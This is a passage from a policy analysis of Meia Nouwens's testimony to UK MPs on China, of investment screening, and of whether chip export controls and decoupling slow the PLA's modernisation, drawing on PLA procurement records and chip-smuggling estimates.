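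### Her advice to British MPs

In February 2021 Nouwens told the House of Commons Defence Committee that meeting China's military, economic, political and technological challenges would require a strategy across the whole of government. She also asked what option poorer countries have if nobody offers them an alternative to Chinese infrastructure or mobile networks. When Charles Parton, another witness, called for liberal-minded democracies to work together, she replied that she wouldn't limit partnerships to democracies. She didn't mention chips or investment screening that day.

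In June 2022 the committee's chair asked her whether Britain was trying to be friends with China while holding it to account. She said that was "absolutely what the relationship with China should look like". In her view, Britain needed the Chinese market but should also discuss disagreements over international law "openly and frankly", and neither should take priority over the other. She added that technology transfer remained a risk for countries like the UK.

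The UK has not adopted the coherent strategy she asked for. In November 2025 the Business and Trade Committee, a different group of MPs, called for an Economic Security Bill and a dedicated minister, according to WiredGov's *UK’s economic security regime “not fit for the future”*. The government accepted four of the committee's recommendations, partly accepted 11 and rejected 10, according to the Commons record in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 5th February 2026* (2026).

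The committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published the results of its China inquiry on 2 November 2026. It complained in *Government has failed to deliver on China promises, says BIST Committee* (2026) that ministers had re-engaged with China before finishing their own audit of the relationship or publishing a strategy. Nouwens had told MPs more than five years earlier that a whole-of-government strategy was necessary.

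The full report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026), proposes sorting trade with China into red, amber and green zones. This resembles Nouwens's advice to define what is closed and leave the rest open, but it is tougher. Ma and Zhang (2026) report in *UK parliamentary committee seeks China trade curbs, tariff preparations*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that Britain would ban all Chinese trade and investment in the red zone, and that the MPs want tariffs ready in case China refuses to rebalance its economy. Nouwens recommended no tariffs in 2018 or 2023.

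The MPs' view on universities is closer to hers. They think a better-resourced security system would let universities safely build lucrative links with China, according to Times Higher Education's *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026).

But those lucrative links can be a weakness. Laura Murphy, who studies forced labour in China, told the May hearing that Chinese officials had been pressing her employer, Sheffield Hallam University, since 2022 to end her research. China blocked the university's website, which reduced student recruitment, and by her account the university eventually "decided to choose the student market over my academic freedom". A list of sensitive technologies wouldn't have protected her. Nouwens's idea of replacement funding comes closer to addressing the problem, but she meant research money and investment, not tuition fees.

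### Does screening cost too much?

At the May hearing, an MP quoted the Confederation of British Industry's warning that the UK must not cut itself off from China, and a complaint from the chambers of commerce that mixed messages from government make firms too cautious. In the EU, Baker McKenzie's *The revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026) expects heavy paperwork and legal uncertainty to persist, and perhaps increase, because investors operating in several countries must still deal with each country separately.

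The amount of Chinese investment at stake is unclear. Stec told the MPs that Britain had received about €85 billion from China since 2020, more than Germany, France, Spain and Poland combined. Later that afternoon, Goodman said China accounted for 0.1% of foreign direct investment coming into Britain. Stec's total probably starts well before 2020, since Chinese investment in Europe had been falling from its 2016 peak. Official statistics can also miss money that arrives through third countries.

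Most deals pass screening. Aline Doussin, a trade lawyer, told the committee that the UK's screening unit had received more than 1,000 notifications in the previous year. She thought Britain attached conditions to only 4% or 5% of clearances, compared with almost half in France. Screening does more damage when a government decides late. Britain blocked the Chinese company Ming Yang's £1.5 billion wind turbine factory after years of negotiations, on security grounds it didn't specify. Clear rules of the kind Nouwens wants would have spared both sides much of that negotiation, even if Britain had still refused.

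She accepts that turning away Chinese money would leave a funding gap, and she wants governments to help fill it. This is the least developed of her six recommendations, and she doesn't say how much it would cost or who would choose the recipients. The cost needn't be huge, since governments wouldn't have to replace Chinese funding for video games, but it could be substantial for robotics or AI start-ups.

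### Would coordination mean following Washington?

The case of Imagination Technologies, a British designer of graphics processors, is a good argument for coordination. In 2017 the US blocked Canyon Bridge, a private equity firm backed by Chinese state money, from buying the American chip company Lattice. Canyon Bridge then bought Imagination, and Britain allowed it. Ron Black, later Imagination's chief executive, told the MPs that the state-owned investor had asked him to transfer British engineers' knowledge to Chinese engineers and then lay off the British ones. He refused and eventually lost his job. This is his own account, and he has been in litigation over it, but Canyon Bridge's move from Lattice to Imagination is the kind of displacement from America to Europe that Nouwens described.

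Coordinating with others can also turn into obeying them. Goodman worried that Britain was "passively outsourcing" its industrial strategy to others' red lines, citing the US commerce secretary's claim that American influence played a part in the takeover of British Steel. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, warned that Britain must shape its own relationship with China or have it shaped in Washington or Beijing.

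In 2018, Nouwens and Legarda argued that the EU should plan around its own goals and interests. In 2023, Nouwens told Congress that the US should not act in isolation. She doesn't say what Europe should do when it disagrees with the US.

That question has become more pressing, and following Washington no longer necessarily means being stricter. Andrew Small of the European Council on Foreign Relations told the MPs that the US had frozen quite a few of its economic security measures during its truce with China. He recommended building different groups of countries for different sectors, only some of which would include the US. His approach fits Nouwens's preference for a wide range of partners better than a single bloc led by Washington would.

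Britain is badly placed to join such groups on investment. EU governments have a legal duty to consult each other about deals that affect more than one of them, but Britain lost its place in that system when it left the EU. Doussin said there may be some coordination with other governments, but no formal legal mechanism for it.

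## Do export controls and decoupling slow the PLA's modernisation?

Nouwens is not known to have said whether chip controls slow the PLA down, so any answer attributed to her is an inference from her general statements about the PLA.

Chip controls can slow the PLA's modernisation only if the capability it wants depends on the restricted chips, the controls stop the PLA from getting them, and equipment is what is holding it back. If any of these conditions is false, the controls may still hurt Chinese AI companies, but the PLA will modernise at about the same speed. Nouwens's evidence is mostly about the third condition, and she thinks equipment usually isn't what holds the PLA back.

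### "Kit is fine"

Nouwens told the House of Commons Defence Committee in February 2021 that she had once asked the PLA about its main challenge and was told that "kit is fine" and the bigger concern was people. She cited the "Five Incapables", a criticism dating from the PLA's current reforms that some of its own commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or manage the unexpected. Outsiders do not know how many commanders this describes.

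In June 2022 she told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the PLA's equipment had been on "a very steep upwards trajectory" but that capability had not necessarily followed. She called this a "heartware" problem. The PLA had made much less progress than it wanted in joint operations, where the services fight to a single plan. Army officers held all five of its regional commands, which she took as a sign that the ground forces still dominated the other services. Networked warfare, which links sensors, commanders and weapons through shared data, was far behind schedule by Xi Jinping's own account. The PLA had also not fought since a border war with Vietnam in 1979, which went badly, and it has never fought the kind of fast, precise and networked war that a war over Taiwan would be.

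Nouwens thought the PLA could outmatch Western air forces in air-to-air missiles, that its army had become good at moving troops between regions, and that distance and timing would favour it in a war close to home. These judgements are over four years old, and her views may have changed.

If Nouwens was right, denying China chips can have only a limited effect, because commanders' poor judgement and mistrust between the army and navy don't depend on access to chips. Part of the problem is political. Flexible forces need junior officers who can make decisions, but Nouwens told MPs in 2021 that the Party would loosen its control only so far, because it feared the PLA would become the army of the state instead of the Party.

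Contact with experienced militaries does help with heartware. Nouwens said in 2021 that the Chinese navy had learned a great deal from working alongside Western navies against pirates in the Gulf of Aden, including communication procedures based on NATO's. Her testimony *China's Foreign Military Sales and Technological Acquisition* (January 2023) mentions around 30 retired Royal Air Force pilots who were believed to have taken well-paid work training Chinese pilots. Selective decoupling might therefore slow the PLA more by stopping such recruitment than by stopping chip sales. Nouwens doesn't make this comparison, but it follows from her diagnosis.

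Engines are the clearest exception to "kit is fine". In 2021 Nouwens called engine production the air force's real weakness, because China's most advanced fighter, the J-20, still used Russian engines. Stealing a design may not solve that problem. She accepts that espionage has reportedly brought the PLA some weapons much sooner than it could have developed them, but she also cites Gilli and Gilli on the difficulty of copying complex ones.

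Gilli and Gilli's argument applies more to chipmaking machines than to chips. The PLA can use a smuggled Nvidia processor without copying it. But to copy the machines that make such processors, China would have to reproduce the accumulated experience of ASML and its suppliers. If they are right, controls on chipmaking tools should stay effective for longer than controls on the chips.

### Could AI make up for weak officers?

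The PLA hopes that AI will help with the weaknesses Nouwens describes, which would make chips more important than her diagnosis suggests. In 2018 she and Legarda wrote about the PLA's hopes for AI. In 2023 she included AI and integrated circuits among the "leapfrog" technologies that Beijing thought could give its forces an asymmetric advantage.

The best evidence of what the PLA wants comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They selected these from a larger set using keyword searches and a language model, had a model translate them, then read a large subset and consulted the Chinese originals. The collection contains nothing classified and no major weapons systems.

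Many of the tenders are for decision-support software, which combines reports and sensor data, shows a commander what is happening and may recommend targets. One was for a system that could control over 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. Other militaries buy such software too, but Probasco and colleagues think the PLA has a special reason to want it, because it distrusts its own officers' decisions.

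Such software could plausibly help with two of the Five Incapables, judging a situation and making operational decisions. It would probably help less with the rest of the heartware problem, because an officer who can't assess a battlefield may not be able to assess the software's output either, and the software needs data from services that are used to working separately. Probasco and colleagues also warn that relying on it too heavily could lead to miscalculation and escalation. The tenders they studied don't show whether any of the systems worked, so the benefit to the PLA is a serious possibility but unproven.

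Nouwens told MPs in 2021 that it was unrealistic to expect the PLA to move to "killer robots" by 2049. After five years of very fast progress in AI, that prediction looks much less safe.

### Military-civil fusion and AI

In June 2022, Nouwens gave MPs a deeper reason than the empty innovation hubs to think that outsiders overestimate military-civil fusion. She said state-owned arms companies and private technology firms had different cultures and didn't trust each other. Beijing could reward cooperation but not necessarily force it, and well-known successes, such as the PLA's use of Alibaba's data expertise, were exceptions.

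Her scepticism matters for chip policy because the US controls apply to China as a whole. They restrict sales to internet companies partly because Washington fears that the PLA will share in whatever those companies build. If fusion mostly fails, the PLA benefits less often than Washington fears, and the controls impose large commercial costs for a modest military gain.

AI seems to be a partial exception to the failures she described. DeepSeek publishes models that others can download and adapt. In dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period in 2025, the PLA requested tools built on these models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a private firm that builds its systems mainly on Huawei chips.

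State-owned groups are still the PLA's leading AI suppliers overall. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* finds that newer suppliers also play a substantial role, though it is unclear whether the fusion policy is the reason. Many PLA tenders still require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out the youngest firms.

Adapting AI software probably requires less trust between the defence and commercial industries than building a missile does. A defence contractor can adapt a DeepSeek model without DeepSeek's help and without sharing secrets with the company. Nouwens may still be right about ships and aircraft, but probably underestimates how easily the PLA can benefit from commercial AI.

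### How much does the PLA need restricted chips?

The PLA's existing weapons mostly don't need the restricted chips. The chips matter for newer uses that involve AI, and for those the PLA can either buy the chips itself or use models that Chinese companies have trained on them.

McFaul and Bresnick give examples of PLA tenders for both hardware and software in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026). In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s for research on modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. In July 2024 a PLA unit sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia's V100 or A100. A unit in Anhui province sought a cyber training range that would work with DeepSeek and other models and be capable of "intelligent attack". Another tender was for a DeepSeek-based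 system to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

The quantities of chips are often small. Sixteen H100s are enough to adapt a model or run experiments, but far too few to train a leading model. The PLA seems to leave that training to commercial developers, and McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing those developers will also slow the PLA. This is the better argument for controls, because no border regime can reliably stop sixteen chips, while a company that needs a hundred thousand has a much harder time hiding them.

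Running a trained model takes less computing power than training one. The Jamestown Foundation reports that, according to PLA researchers, DeepSeek's models are efficient enough to do advanced reasoning on Huawei processors far less advanced than the best available. But some of their claims rest on small tests, and other Chinese military researchers are doubtful. One group found that a DeepSeek model sometimes gave unstable tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

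Some military AI doesn't need advanced chips. Bresnick's main example in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* (2026) is computer vision, which can identify a ship or vehicle in an image. He favours strict controls but concedes that they wouldn't endanger all of China's military AI plans.

Nvidia goes much further and says that China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications. The company wants to sell chips there, but it may well be right about the number the PLA needs for its own computers. American chips do matter to the PLA, however. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that developers trained over 90% of the 130 language models released in China between 2017 and 2024 on Western hardware.

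### Do the controls keep the chips out?

WireScreen, an American company that sells data on Chinese businesses, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them named a specific AI chip. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) counts 177 records for Nvidia's A100, 70 for the A800, 58 for the H100 and 17 for the H800.

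Some of the 177 A100 records may describe legal purchases, because that chip could be sold in China until late 2022. The H100 records are less likely to, because the US restricted that chip just as it was coming onto the market.

WireScreen's title also overstates what the records can prove. A tender shows that a unit wanted a chip, and an award shows that a company promised to supply something. Neither shows that the chip arrived, let alone that it made the PLA more dangerous. The Wire China describes the same research more carefully, noting that the records don't show whether restricted items reached the military.

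The same problem affects a July 2026 investigation by The Wire China, which compared Nvidia's list of Chinese partners with procurement records. It found that at least 23 partners had won contracts since 2022 from buyers the US had blacklisted for military ties. The average contract was worth about $250,000. Some buyers requested Nvidia chips or their equivalent, but not all the deals involved Nvidia products, and Chinese companies can legally sell some of Nvidia's weaker products even to blacklisted universities.

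Some restricted technology has probably reached the PLA despite the controls. In 2022 a company called Sitonholy won a contract to supply data-processing accelerators to a PLA cyber unit. The records don't show whether it delivered them, but in 2024 the US Commerce Department sanctioned it for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation.

The controls have also caused problems for the PLA. WireScreen found failed tenders, shortages and a growing number of middlemen, some with a single employee. The largest contract it documented was worth about $55 million, for a computing cluster at the National University of Defence Technology, which has been on a US blacklist since 2015. The PLA's logistics force also arranged to rent computing time from a Chinese company for about $2.8 million. There is no shipment to stop in that case, because the military uses the chips remotely while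 they stay in a commercial data centre in China.

In *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, Dent (2026) calls Washington's November 2026 controls the most serious effort yet to close the loopholes, but thinks significant ones remain. Even a rule on remote access can do little about chips already in China.

Far more chips are smuggled into China than the PLA is known to have ordered. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers brought around 140,000 American chips into China in 2024. The PLA could meet many of the requests in these tenders with a tiny fraction of those chips.

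China's own production is harder to judge. Bresnick reports that Huawei will make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, with less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors will produce. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, expect China to print millions of high-end dies, the pieces of silicon that go into such chips, on several hundred older lithography machines. Both estimates could be right, since a chip may contain more than one die and many dies are faulty. Fedasiuk and Torres want tighter limits on buying, upgrading and servicing those machines.

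CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* forecasts that Chinese suppliers may have half of the country's AI chip market in 2026. That share wouldn't by itself show that they are catching up rapidly, since a supplier can win half of a market simply because its best competitor isn't allowed to sell there. David Feith, who supports the controls, told Congress in June 2026 that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly called limited access to advanced chips the main constraint on their AI ambitions.

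This suggests that the controls restrict China's AI companies far more than they restrict the PLA's own purchases. Any military effect comes mostly from commercial models being weaker or released later.

### Is a delay worth having?

Bresnick and McFaul (2025), in *China wants an AI-powered military built with Nvidia chips*, argue that relaxing export controls would endanger American security, though neither expects the controls to stop China. Bresnick calls them "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time" and wants much better enforcement. He also rejects the common objection that they push China towards self-sufficiency, arguing that Beijing will subsidise its chipmakers regardless because it knows Washington could cut it off at any time.

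He is probably right about the subsidies, but strict controls also bring Chinese chipmakers customers, which subsidies alone may not.

On the sceptical side, Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI further. Bresnick would agree. The disagreement is over how long the controls can delay China, and whether the delay justifies the lost sales and the risk of Chinese retaliation.

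The Cold War precedent is discouraging. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a permanent committee that coordinated restrictions on strategic exports to the Soviet bloc, and they soon applied stricter rules to China. Britain abandoned the extra restrictions on China in 1957 because it wanted the trade. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. CoCom at least made decisions by consensus, whereas the chip controls depend on separate national rules. But the chip controls have the advantage that only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, while many could make a good machine tool.

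The timing of a delay also matters. Jennifer Kavanagh, director of military analysis at the think tank Defense Priorities, told Nikkei Asia that a new round of controls would not stop technologies already on track for 2027. US intelligence agencies believe Xi has ordered the PLA to be ready by then for an operation against Taiwan. Kavanagh said "the prime target is probably capabilities that would be ready in 2035."

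In 2021 Nouwens told MPs to concentrate on 2035. She thought people who saw 2027 as a new deadline for military modernisation had misread a Chinese text, which called for faster modernisation in one sentence and mentioned 2027 in another. By 2035 the PLA is supposed to be fully modern and able to take on the United States in China's own region. Export controls that began in 2022 have time to affect that goal, but China also has until 2035 to learn to make the chips itself.
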